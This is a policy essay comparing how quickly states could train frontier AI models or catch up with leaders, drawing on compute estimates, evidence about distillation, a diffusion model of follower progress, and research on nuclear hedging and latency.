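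For a state that already has its chips, the critical path includes the experiments that precede the training run. They are hard to skip, and Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, calls them essential before a developer commits to a long and expensive run. Recruiting staff, collecting data and writing software can overlap with the experiments, and more chips shorten both the experiments and the run.

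The state without chips can save some time by opening its site in stages, because developers can add chips during a training run, as Epoch AI notes. If half the chips were working by month 8, training could begin then and finish around month 15 instead of month 17. But a refused export licence could delay the project indefinitely. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that if China bought three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, it would gain more computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029. A state that has to replace such a purchase with its own production therefore adds years to its schedule.

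### How long the training run takes

The length of the final run follows from a simple formula, much like the one for uranium:

time = C / (N x p x u)

C is the number of operations the run needs, N is the number of chips, p is the peak speed of one chip and u is the share of that speed the developer achieves. According to Epoch AI, the largest run whose size is known is still that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It took about 5 x 10^26 operations. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second. A cluster of 100,000 H100s working at 40 per cent of peak does 4 x 10^19 operations a second, so it would need 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days, to complete a run of that size.

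The estimate depends heavily on u, which is below 100 per cent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives 40 to 70 per cent for the largest training runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15 to 35 per cent for Chinese developers, whose H800 chips have slower connections, and no more than about 20 per cent for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of refinement. The same run takes 83 days at 70 per cent and more than a year at 15 per cent. A less experienced team would probably be towards the slow end.

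The formula can also be used to estimate the cost of a training run. Running 100,000 chips for 145 days uses about 350 million chip-hours, which would cost between $500 million and $1 billion at the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume.

Outsiders can estimate C from the size of the model and its training data, because training takes about six operations per active weight for each token, or fragment of text. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a model with 23 billion active weights and 18 trillion tokens of data, so training it takes about 2.5 x 10^24 operations. Open Athena announced the run on 2 September 2026 and expected the main part to finish on 1 December. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a run of that size and length needs only about 800 H100s.

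Grok 4's training run is now well over a year old, and Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If a run in mid-2026 was five times the size of Grok 4's, the final run alone would take two years on 100,000 chips, or 145 days on 500,000, at 40 per cent of peak speed. But Grok 4 is a poor base for this projection because it was unusually large for its ability, as Epoch AI's estimates in the table show.

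| Model | Operations | Epoch's capability score | On 100,000 H100s | On 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 x 10^25 | 126 | 6 days | 2 months |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5 x 10^26 | 147 | 145 days | 4 years |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6.6 x 10^25 | 150 | 19 days | 6 months |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 5.8 x 10^24 | 148 | 2 days | 17 days |

Epoch marks the figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative. Even so, six months after Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 scored about as well with roughly one per cent of the compute. Better methods explain some of this, and Moonshot may also have learned from stronger models. Benchmark scores probably overstate Kimi's abilities somewhat. Still, a state aiming at last year's frontier can plan for a much smaller training run than the one that first reached it.

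### What the experiments add

Most of the compute goes into work before the final training run. Denain and Wu compared spending on the two using estimates of OpenAI's spending in 2024 and the accounts that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took 9.6 per cent of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, and models that the companies never released.

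Spending on rented chips roughly measures chip-time, so these shares can extend the earlier calculation. If the 145-day run is 22.6 per cent of the work, the whole programme takes about 21 months on the same 100,000 chips. At OpenAI's share, it takes about four years. To fit the extra work into the four months the schedule allows, a state would need about 400,000 to 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The eleven-month estimate for a state with 100,000 chips therefore assumes that it already knows most of the recipe.

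That assumption has some basis. A company behind the frontier can learn from others which ideas work and skip many failed experiments, so it should be able to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent without its video models. Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to settle the question. The shares also cover everything a company did in a year, so they overstate the experiments needed for any one model.

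Counting only the compute used in final training runs can also make a developer appear to be slowing down when its overall effort is growing. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's total research and development spending on compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

### Comparing states

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI used about half of its chips for research and training. The next table compares that half with one known cluster in each of four other countries. China's is a data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses only Huawei chips, and its figure comes from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. France's is the first phase of a data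 centre that Mistral announced in 2025, with 18,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, each equivalent to about two and a half H100s. Germany's Jupiter and the UK's Isambard-AI are public supercomputers.

| State | Cluster | H100-equivalents | Run the size of Grok 4's | Run the size of Kimi K2.5's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Half of OpenAI's chips | 870,000 | 17 days | 5 hours |
| China | Horinger | 81,000 | 6 months | 2 days |
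| France | Mistral (announced) | 45,000 | 11 months | 4 days |
| Germany | Jupiter | 24,000 | 20 months | 7 days |
| United Kingdom | Isambard-AI | 5,400 | 7 years | 1 month |

The times again assume 40 per cent of peak speed and cover only the final training run. Each country has more computing power than the one cluster counted here. The United States has several companies of OpenAI's size, and China in particular has far more chips than those at Horinger, including imported ones.

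China does not need a breakout to reach the lower threshold, because its companies routinely train models like Kimi K2.5. It is unclear whether it could carry out a very large run without foreign chips. Horinger might take a year to complete a run of Grok 4's size if Huawei's chips achieve only 20 per cent of their peak speed. China is also building larger sites. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) relays a report that Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt site with only Chinese chips and switched on part of it. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines.

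France, Germany and Britain have different gaps. France has an experienced team in Mistral. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Mistral's best model scored 1,416 in March 2026 on a leaderboard where people vote between anonymous answers, close to DeepSeek's 1,424 and further behind Anthropic's 1,503. Germany has a large public cluster but no developer of Mistral's standing. Britain has plenty of researchers, though many work for American companies, and its public cluster is small. If the three countries pooled these clusters and could train across them without losing speed, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about six and a half months.

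Pooling compute matters because a very long training run can finish later than a shorter one started months afterward. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, while chips provide about 1.35 times as much compute per dollar each year. If a run would take more than about nine months, a developer would finish sooner by waiting for better algorithms and chips. A state that can't buy new chips gains only from the algorithms, but it can still finish a long run sooner by waiting. If Germany waited six months before starting its 20-month run on Jupiter, it would finish more than two months sooner, provided it could learn the new methods.

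The United Arab Emirates has a different weakness, since its latency depends on US consent. Its partnership with the United States gives it access to frontier chips, and in return, Song and colleagues report, it accepts export controls and limits on working with China. Japan's nuclear latency similarly depends partly on Britain and France agreeing to return its plutonium.

Published estimates of how long a particular state would need are scarce, and they use different thresholds. Ward-Jackson and McBride cite an estimate of $300 billion and ten years for Europe to build its own complete set of digital technology, which covers far more than an AI model. Woodward and Rogoyski don't estimate a time, but they judge that small and middle powers can't train models at the leaders' pace because the cost of staying at the frontier rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 every year. They think these countries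 can realistically control where models run, what data they use and how public bodies deploy them.

### Starting from open weights

Starting with an open-weight model is roughly like starting a bomb programme with partly enriched uranium. Most of the work is already done, so a state can skip the main training run and go straight to refining the model.

The best-documented example is in *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the information company Thomson Reuters worked with Imperial College London to further train an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba for legal, tax and news work. The team had no more than three dozen engineers and scientists and used at most 368 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Development took three months from the first experiments with Alibaba's model. The final run lasted three weeks and cost less than $450,000, roughly a thousandth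 of the cost of the 145-day run. The whole effort cost about $40 million, most of it for reusable research and infrastructure that took considerably longer than three months to build. A state starting without similar research and infrastructure would be unlikely to match the three-month development time.

On the developers' own mix of tests, the average score rose from 73.0 to 78.5, just short of the 79.5 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The new training also raised the political neutrality score from 51.5 to 97.3, which would matter to a government worried about political bias in a Chinese model. But the tests are weighted heavily towards law, and the coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9, compared with 57.4 for Opus 4.8. Coding would matter more than legal skill to a state that wanted AI for cyber defence or to speed up its own AI research.

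Ward-Jackson and McBride want European governments to build up the same skills before a crisis. They point to Singapore's state-backed SEA-LION programme, which adapts open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba. Their plan also includes enough shared compute and good data for serious training from scratch, because adapting someone else's model doesn't teach a team how to make its own.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control over the data behind Alibaba's model and still depend on foreign hardware. Anything Alibaba put into the model, deliberately or not, may have survived the extra training. The state would also depend on other developers for its next starting point. If they stopped publishing their weights, the state could keep using the last model it had downloaded but would need a full training run of its own to replace it.

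## How catching up works when the frontier keeps moving

The 19-month schedule worked out earlier for a state without chips doesn't account for the progress the leaders would make in that time, or for the state probably picking up some of what they learned. Nuclear breakout estimates also leave out both effects, which is reasonable for bombs.

### What a bomb has and a model lacks

A uranium bomb of the 1945 type could still destroy a city, so a state that builds one eighty years late gets much of what the first builder had. AI models lose their value faster than bombs and are much easier to copy. GPT-4 led the field in March 2023, and by January 2026 anyone could download a model that scored well above it.

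Outsiders can tell more easily when a state has built a bomb than when it has reached frontier AI. The Soviet Union tested its first device in 1949 without announcing it. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute recounts how British and American weather aircraft picked up radioactive samples on paper filters in the days and weeks afterwards. Even then, some senior officials in Washington would not accept that the American monopoly had ended until they saw more intelligence. According to the essay, nothing like those filters will exist when someone first deploys a superintelligent system.

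If a company releases its model, outsiders can at least test it, as British and American government testers did with Kimi K3. But test scores are weaker evidence of a state's AI capability than fallout is of a nuclear test. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), a developer can use distillation to approach a stronger model's benchmark scores without matching its other behaviour. A state could therefore appear to have reached the frontier when it hasn't. It could also keep a good model secret and appear further behind than it is.

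### Whether there is anything to count

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, object to the whole comparison. They call treating AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap a category error, because AI is a general-purpose capability. The same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and an inspector taking inventory would see no difference.

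Like Vaynman and Volpe's objection, this one counts more against treaties than against estimates of how fast a rival could build a model. Dodge and Hochberg describe a competition over compute, chip factories, talent and energy, and they want the United States to deny those inputs to China. A government can't run such a policy without some idea of how much its rival has. Dodge and Hochberg also think inspectors could not enforce limits on these inputs, and they may be right. But errors that would ruin a treaty can be acceptable in an estimate. If an analyst's count of a rival's chips is off by a fifth, the estimated training time shifts by roughly a fifth, whereas a treaty inspector who misses a fifth of the chips may have missed a secret programme.

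Knowledge is the hardest input to measure. Two states with the same chips can be a year apart in AI capability if only one has access to the leader's methods.

### How knowledge reaches a follower

Diffusion is the part of a follower's progress that comes from the leader's knowledge. That knowledge can spread through published work, people who change jobs, the outputs of the leader's models, or stolen weights.

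Publication is the most open of these routes. The United States restricts sales of its best chips to China but not the release of open-weight models, so Chinese developers can build on American models trained on chips that they can't easily buy, as *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out. American developers can also build on Chinese models. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that Chinese open models had overtaken American ones in downloads. Followers also learn from one another. According to Chan (2026), Z.ai has adopted a compute-saving method that DeepSeek published.

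Hiring can spread unpublished knowledge, such as which experiments failed. This could save a follower a lot of compute, since most of a developer's research compute goes to work other than final training runs. The spread of this knowledge is hard to measure. According to a Carnegie Endowment analysis, 41 per cent of sampled authors from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, worked in China in 2025 and 34 per cent in the United States. Those figures don't show what researchers know about their former employers' projects.

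Stealing weights would let a follower catch up most suddenly, because with enough chips to run the stolen model, it would match the model's developer the day it got the file. The main accusations against Chinese developers in 2026 concerned the outputs of American models rather than their weights.

### The evidence on distillation

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax followed the frontier by moving nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

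Anthropic published larger figures in September, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists them. Anthropic did not measure every company over the same period, so the last column of the table converts the totals to a daily rate.

| Company | Exchanges attributed to it | Period in 2026 | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
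| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, including all of those in the table except Xiaomi. According to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026), OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation later that month. The best evidence that does not come from an American competitor or government is probably Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs* (2026). Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that Chinese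 organisations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways.

China's commerce ministry called the American agencies' claims "groundless and legally unsound". *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese company SenseTime, who describes distillation as a technique used across the industry and the accusations as an attempt to hold China back. Distillation is common, and it isn't illegal. Anthropic distils its own models, but objects to competitors distilling them covertly and without permission. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using distilled data to train Kimi K3.

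For estimating a lead, how much the exchanges helped matters more than whether they took place, and a count of exchanges doesn't show how much they helped. Anthropic argues that much of China's progress came from American models, so outsiders are wrong to read it as proof that export controls have failed. In July, Tarun Chhabra, the company's head of national security policy, estimated that the American lead was six to nine months and could have been 12 to 18 without distillation (Seth 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, since it sells the models in question and supports export controls. Chan thinks distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain Chinese progress, pointing to original work that American researchers recognise.

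Experiments give some idea of how much a follower gains by training on the output of stronger models. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a very small open model on the written reasoning of three commercial American models. Its score on a set of simple mathematics problems rose from under 1 per cent to 52–55 per cent, compared with 3 per cent when it trained on questions and answers alone. On a harder set, it scored 12–16 per cent after training on the reasoning and 11 per cent after training on questions and answers alone. It is hard to know how far these results apply to models hundreds of times larger.

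许 (2026) reports a more relevant test by Anthropic in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. A model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on a standard coding benchmark, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8 per cent. Withholding the full reasoning lowered the copy's score by about nine percentage points, but the copy was still capable.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect from the company by 90 to 99 per cent. Diffusion would fall by much less, because distillers can turn to companies with weaker defences and the other channels stay open. But the estimate suggests that a leader can influence how fast its knowledge spreads.

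### Gan's model of a follower

Gan's November 2026 model uses diffusion to estimate how far behind a follower is in time. It distinguishes the raw lead (the number of months since the leader was where the follower is now) from the catch-up time (the number of months the follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped). The two can be very different because a follower that has relied on the leader's ideas slows down when the leader stops producing new ones.

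In the simple version, the follower's speed has two parts:

speed = a + δG

Here a is the progress the follower makes each month through its own research, G is the remaining gap in capability, and δ is the share of that gap that diffusion closes each month. If δ is 0.1, diffusion closes a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so the follower gains less from it as the gap shrinks.

Now suppose the leader stops when the gap is G₀. Let u be the ratio of diffusion to own research at that moment, so u = δG₀/a, and the follower's starting speed is a(1 + u). As the gap closes, the diffusion part fades, and the follower's speed falls by a constant proportion δ each month. After t months its speed is a(1 + u)e^(−δt). When the gap reaches zero, there is no diffusion left and the speed is just a. Setting the two equal gives the catch-up time:

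catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

The raw lead is simpler. If the follower was keeping pace before the leader stopped, it was moving at a(1 + u) a month, and at that speed it would cover the gap in G₀ / (a(1 + u)) months. Since G₀ = ua/δ, the raw lead is u / (δ(1 + u)). Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead removes δ:

catch-up time / raw lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

If the follower relies entirely on its own research, u is zero and the ratio is 1, so the catch-up time equals the raw lead. The ratio rises as the follower depends more on the leader.

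Gan uses a raw lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months, so the ratio of catch-up time to lead is 2. This makes u about 3.9, since 4.9 × ln(4.9) / 3.9 ≈ 2. When the leader stops, diffusion accounts for u / (1 + u), or about 80 per cent, of the follower's progress. The value of δ is ln(4.9) / 12, or about 13 per cent a month. The next table follows this example through the year after the leader stops, with the gap measured in months of progress at the old pace.

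| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap | Follower's speed, compared with before | Share of progress from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 67% | 70% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 45% | 55% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 30% | 33% |
| 12 | 0 | 20% | 0% |

The follower closes about two thirds of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest.

The 80 per cent figure is quite sensitive to the raw lead. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, diffusion supplies 94 per cent of the follower's progress when the raw lead is four months and 58 per cent when it is eight.

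Unlike the simple version, Gan's full model assumes that compute doubles every six months and that better models make research faster. When Gan fits this model to the same six and 12 months, diffusion closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month and accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress.

### Why a stronger follower catches up sooner

In the full model, a follower that is six months behind and learns nothing from the leader, but has as much compute, catches up in 4.4 months. This is less than the six-month lead because compute has grown, so the follower has more than the leader had at the same stage. The follower also doesn't slow down as it closes the gap, because none of its progress depends on the leader.

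A raw lead of six months could therefore mean a catch-up time of about four months to a year, depending on how the follower has been keeping up.

Gan's baseline catch-up time of 12 months looks too long for China, because it assumes the follower's own research is only as fast as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would allow. China has about a fifth as much AI compute as the United States, on the Tony Blair Institute estimate cited earlier. Another of Gan's cases is closer to this, with the follower's research running at 42 per cent of the leader's speed, which in the model takes about 18 per cent of the leader's compute. The follower then gets 41 per cent of its progress from diffusion and catches up in 7.6 months. This comparison is rough, because both countries use many of their chips to serve customers and Chinese developers may get less out of each chip. But if Chinese developers use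 their compute about as well as American ones do, the model suggests a catch-up time closer to eight months than 12.

### What slowing a follower gains

Gan also calculates how long interference would delay the follower beyond the 12-month baseline. Halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3. Gan treats the diffusion case as a rough stand-in for better security at the leader's laboratories, and the other two as rough stand-ins for chip restrictions.

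Halving diffusion, which supplies four fifths of the follower's progress, lengthens the catch-up time by only about a quarter, because the last part of the journey is the slowest and the follower covers most of it through its own research. The three cuts also differ in size, so they don't show which policy is best value. In the simple model, cutting own research by 10 per cent adds about a tenth of the raw lead to the catch-up time, and cutting diffusion by 10 per cent adds about a tenth of the difference between the catch-up time and the raw lead. With a raw lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months, either cut adds about 0.6 months.

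These figures all assume that the leader stops. If it keeps going at a steady pace, the simple model implies that the gap settles at the leader's speed minus the follower's own research speed, divided by δ. In the worked example, the gap stays at six months with the original numbers. If the follower's own research slows by a quarter, the gap grows only to about 6.4 months. If diffusion halves instead, the gap grows towards 12 months, passing nine after about ten months. So when the leader keeps moving, cutting diffusion widens the gap far more than cutting the follower's research, at least when the follower depends on diffusion as heavily as this one does.

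The same formula applies to Chhabra's claim that the lead would have been 12 to 18 months without distillation, instead of six to nine. If distillation halves the lead, the simple model implies that it accounts for half of all diffusion, or about 40 per cent of the follower's progress. Someone who agrees with Chan that distillation has only a limited effect should find that figure too high.

### Replacing judgments with measurements

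The main inputs to Gan's results are judgments rather than measurements. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes a growth rate for compute, and assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. The 81 per cent share follows from these inputs, and Gan says it was not measured directly.

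Researchers could replace some of the assumed values with measurements. The raw lead is the easiest to measure, because they only need to record when the leader and the follower pass the same test. The tests would need scores that distillation can't easily inflate, such as those from long practical tasks that nobody has published.

A follower's own research speed is hard to observe, but ByteDance may offer a comparison. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result. If ByteDance kept to the ban, comparing its progress with that of similar companies that distill would show roughly how much distillation speeds up a follower. The comparison would have to allow for differences in compute and staff, and ByteDance's progress would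 still depend partly on published work.

Researchers could estimate the diffusion rate from the effect of Anthropic's new safeguards against distillation. If the safeguards work and other American companies adopt similar ones, Chinese models should start falling further behind during 2027. If the gap doesn't change, distillation probably mattered less than Anthropic thinks, or distillers found a way around the safeguards. Developers could also repeat Anthropic's coding test with much larger models and more kinds of task to estimate directly how much a model gains from a given amount of another model's output.

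### When AI speeds up AI research

The full version of Gan's model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes the leader 18 months, a figure also taken from the AI Futures Project. Given the same compute, research runs ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the beginning, so by Gan's formula the leader covers about 10 per cent of the distance in the first six months, 20 per cent in the next six and 70 per cent in the last six.

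A six-month lead represents about seven times as much capability at the end of the period as after the first six months. A follower six months behind on the same path would be only 30 per cent of the way when the leader finished. If a large enough capability gap would let the leader do something decisive, such as disable a rival's defences, a lead that stays at six months becomes much more valuable over time.

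However, the follower's research also speeds up as its own models improve, its compute keeps growing, and a wider gap gives it more to learn. When both sides race at full speed in Gan's model, the catch-up time doesn't grow. It starts at 12 months and falls as low as 9.9.

That result depends on Gan's assumption that the follower absorbs the same share of the gap through diffusion every month, even when the gap is widening very fast. This seems doubtful if the leader keeps its strongest models for its own researchers, because competitors can't distil a model they can't query. In that case the lead would probably grow. Gan's model also assumes that only the follower's own models speed up its research. In practice, its staff might also use the leader's commercial models to write code and run experiments, which would help it catch up. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but judging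 by its own figures, Chinese developers have had plenty of access.

Theft would help the follower most near the end of the period, when stealing a single file of weights could give it the results of the leader's fastest months of progress.

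## Why states stop short: hedging in nuclear policy and in AI

Breakout time and catch-up time are both measured from when a government decides to go ahead. Most governments that could have built a bomb never made that decision or reversed it. Among the states that could enrich uranium or extract plutonium but never completed a bomb, *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) counts 17 that had a weapons programme at some point and five, including Canada and Belgium, that only ever had energy programmes.

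Many latent states had security reasons for getting close to a bomb but chose not to build one. In Whitlark and Mehta's statistical analysis, alliances, long-running rivalries and economic capacity pushed states towards latency, while energy needs generally did not.

In *Never Say Never Again* (2002), Ariel Levite defined nuclear hedging as a national strategy between pursuing nuclear weapons and giving them up. A hedging state keeps, or appears to keep, a viable option to build them with its own technology within several weeks to a few years. Levite wanted to explain why the dozens of nuclear states feared in the 1960s had not appeared, and attributed this mainly to the political climate that the United States created.

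In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, Levite and Dalton (2026) suggest three overlapping reasons why states stop short of a bomb, though they don't think anyone can prove them. Some states accepted an ally's protection instead. West Germany and Italy, which had explored nuclear weapons more seriously than most NATO members, got a share in the alliance's nuclear arrangements. Others decided that the risks outweighed the benefits, as South Korea may have done in the 1970s when Washington threatened to withdraw its protection. In Japan, public aversion to nuclear weapons has held leaders back, and some leaders elsewhere may have feared that once they had built up the scientists, factories and officials needed to get close to a bomb, they would be unable to stop. North Korea and Pakistan did build bombs, apparently because they concluded that the drawbacks of staying just short of one would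 be almost as great as those of having one.

### Six ways to approach a bomb

In *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), the MIT political scientist Vipin Narang studies how states pursue nuclear weapons, not only why they want them. He sorts states into six types, three that hedge and three that actively pursue a bomb. In *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, a review of the book, Shaw (2022) explains how the answers to a few questions about a state's situation place it in one of these types.

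A state that faces no acute threat is likely to be a technical hedger, which develops useful technology and leaves open whether to build weapons. Brazil did this, and even prepared two shafts for nuclear tests that it never carried out.

If a state does face a threat but a great power has formally promised to protect it, Narang expects insurance hedging, in which the state prepares to build a bomb in case the promise fails. Japan has made clear to the United States that it would build nuclear weapons without a firm American guarantee. When threats to Japan grow, its leaders tend to mention the option in public, and the United States responds by reaffirming its protection.

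For a threatened state without a protector, the outcome depends on domestic politics. If its leaders can't agree on whether they want a bomb, it becomes a hard hedger, which puts much of a weapons programme in place but leaves the decision open. Sweden was one during the Cold War. According to Levite and Dalton, its exploration of nuclear weapons in the 1950s led the United States to help it with civil nuclear energy and tacitly promise to protect it.

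When leaders agree that they want a bomb, their strategy depends on who could stop them. A sprinter is too strong for others to stop and builds as fast as it can, as the Soviet Union did when it tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima. A state that others could stop may find shelter with a major power that needs its help, as Pakistan did after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when the United States cared more about Pakistan's cooperation than about its bomb programme. A state with neither strength nor shelter has to hide, and most hiders get caught. Israel bombed Syria's secret reactor in 2007, when Narang thinks it was only weeks from completion. South Africa is the only hider that built a bomb.

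MIT News' *How countries go nuclear and why some do not* reports that Narang's model correctly classifies more than 85 per cent of historical cases. Narang developed the theory from the same history, which makes that result less impressive. Shaw points out that Narang's book leaves out states that never seriously considered a bomb, so it can't explain why they didn't.

States can also change type, or fit one poorly. MIT News lists India among the sprinters, but by Levite and Dalton's account, India exploded a device in 1974 and didn't start making weapons until the late 1980s or early 1990s. For much of the time in between, it looked more like a hedger.

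### Whether latency protects a state

Governments might hedge because being close to having a bomb gives them some of the protection of having one. Fuhrmann thinks this is possible, and *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter of Fuhrmann's *Influence Without Arms*, describes three ways it could work.

| Form of deterrence | The threat | Example |
|---|---|---|
| By proliferation | "Attack us and we will build a bomb" | In 1977 a Yugoslav general said publicly that his country would arm if anyone attacked it |
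| By delayed attack | "Attack us and we will build a bomb and use it" | American intelligence estimated in 1999 that Japan could build a crude device within a year, perhaps soon enough to use in a long war |
| By doubt | "We may already have a bomb" | In 1991 American commanders worried that Iraq might use a nuclear device against their troops |

A threat to build a bomb is easier to believe than a threat to use one, but it is also less frightening. It works only if the other side believes that the state will hold back when left alone. The examples show how governments have tried to use latency, but not that it worked. The American-led coalition attacked Iraq's positions in 1991 despite its worries about a nuclear device.

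*U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* (Fuhrmann 2025) summarises evidence from 20 case studies and statistical models that latency works. States that could make fissile material and kept their programmes restrained had fewer crises, closer foreign policy alignment with their rivals and a lower risk that their adversaries would build bombs. American allies in this group also hosted more American troops. Fuhrmann counts a programme as unrestrained when leaders have decided to build a bomb, have made it a national priority with broad support and do not intend to turn back. States with unrestrained programmes got less reliable protection and faced more preventive attacks and arms races.

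Mehta and Whitlark reach the opposite conclusion in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017). They compared several measures of latency with a range of military and bargaining outcomes and found that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They expected the enrichment plants Iran kept under the 2015 deal to do the country more harm than good.

Much of the disagreement may come from how each study groups states. If latency protects restrained states and endangers unrestrained ones, a study that combines them could find little or no protection on average. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Fuhrmann and Tkach earlier found that latent states in general were less likely to be targets in disputes.

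A second difficulty is that external threats can lead states to develop latency. If rivalries push states to build enrichment plants, as Whitlark and Mehta found, the states with plants were already more likely than others to face threats. Statistical models can correct for this only as well as they measure how threatened each state was beforehand. Any error would tend to make latency look more harmful than it is.

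### Latency as a bargaining chip

Besides deterring an attack, a state can use latency to bargain for something it wants. In *Atomic Leverage*, Volpe (2017) studied how South Korea, Japan and North Korea used the prospect of a bomb to win concessions from the United States. Japan used that prospect when it sought the return of Okinawa, which the United States had occupied since the Second World War. In the early 1990s, North Korea threatened to make plutonium for weapons unless the United States helped it with energy.

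To succeed, a state has to convince other governments that it could build a bomb and also that it won't if it gets what it wants. As it gets closer to a bomb, they find the threat easier to believe but increasingly doubt that it will stop. Volpe therefore expects states with a middle level of capacity to do best. In the cases studied, that level began when a state could produce fissile material.

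Fuhrmann accepts that a latent state has to reassure others but thinks it deters better the closer it is to a bomb. The two positions are close and differ mainly on whether a state weeks from a bomb can still credibly promise not to build one.

### What happened to Iran

Iran has been the hardest test of these theories. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026), an article in the Texas National Security Review, traces Iran's nuclear strategy after the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023. Iran was then a hard hedger, able to produce enough material for a bomb within weeks. For the first time, its officials threatened to build nuclear weapons if others crossed certain lines. In February 2024, a former head of its atomic energy agency compared a bomb to a car and said Iran had already made the engine and the gearbox.

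At first the approach seemed to work. It probably helped to discourage a stronger American response to attacks by groups Iran supported. But during 2024 Iran's other defences weakened, and its leaders came to believe they had to protect the nuclear programme. They stopped drawing attention to it while moving closer to being able to make a weapon. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and began a broader campaign in February 2026.

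The article argues that, by Fuhrmann's standards, Iran's latency should have deterred the attack, since Iran could make fissile material, its vital interests were at stake and its programme was not clearly meant to produce a weapon. But two months before the first strikes, Fuhrmann wrote that some American and Israeli officials believed Iran was determined to build a bomb. This belief ruled out deterrence by proliferation and made an attack more likely. Fuhrmann thought Iran could still deter an attack by threatening delayed retaliation or creating doubt about whether it had a bomb, but neither prevented the strikes.

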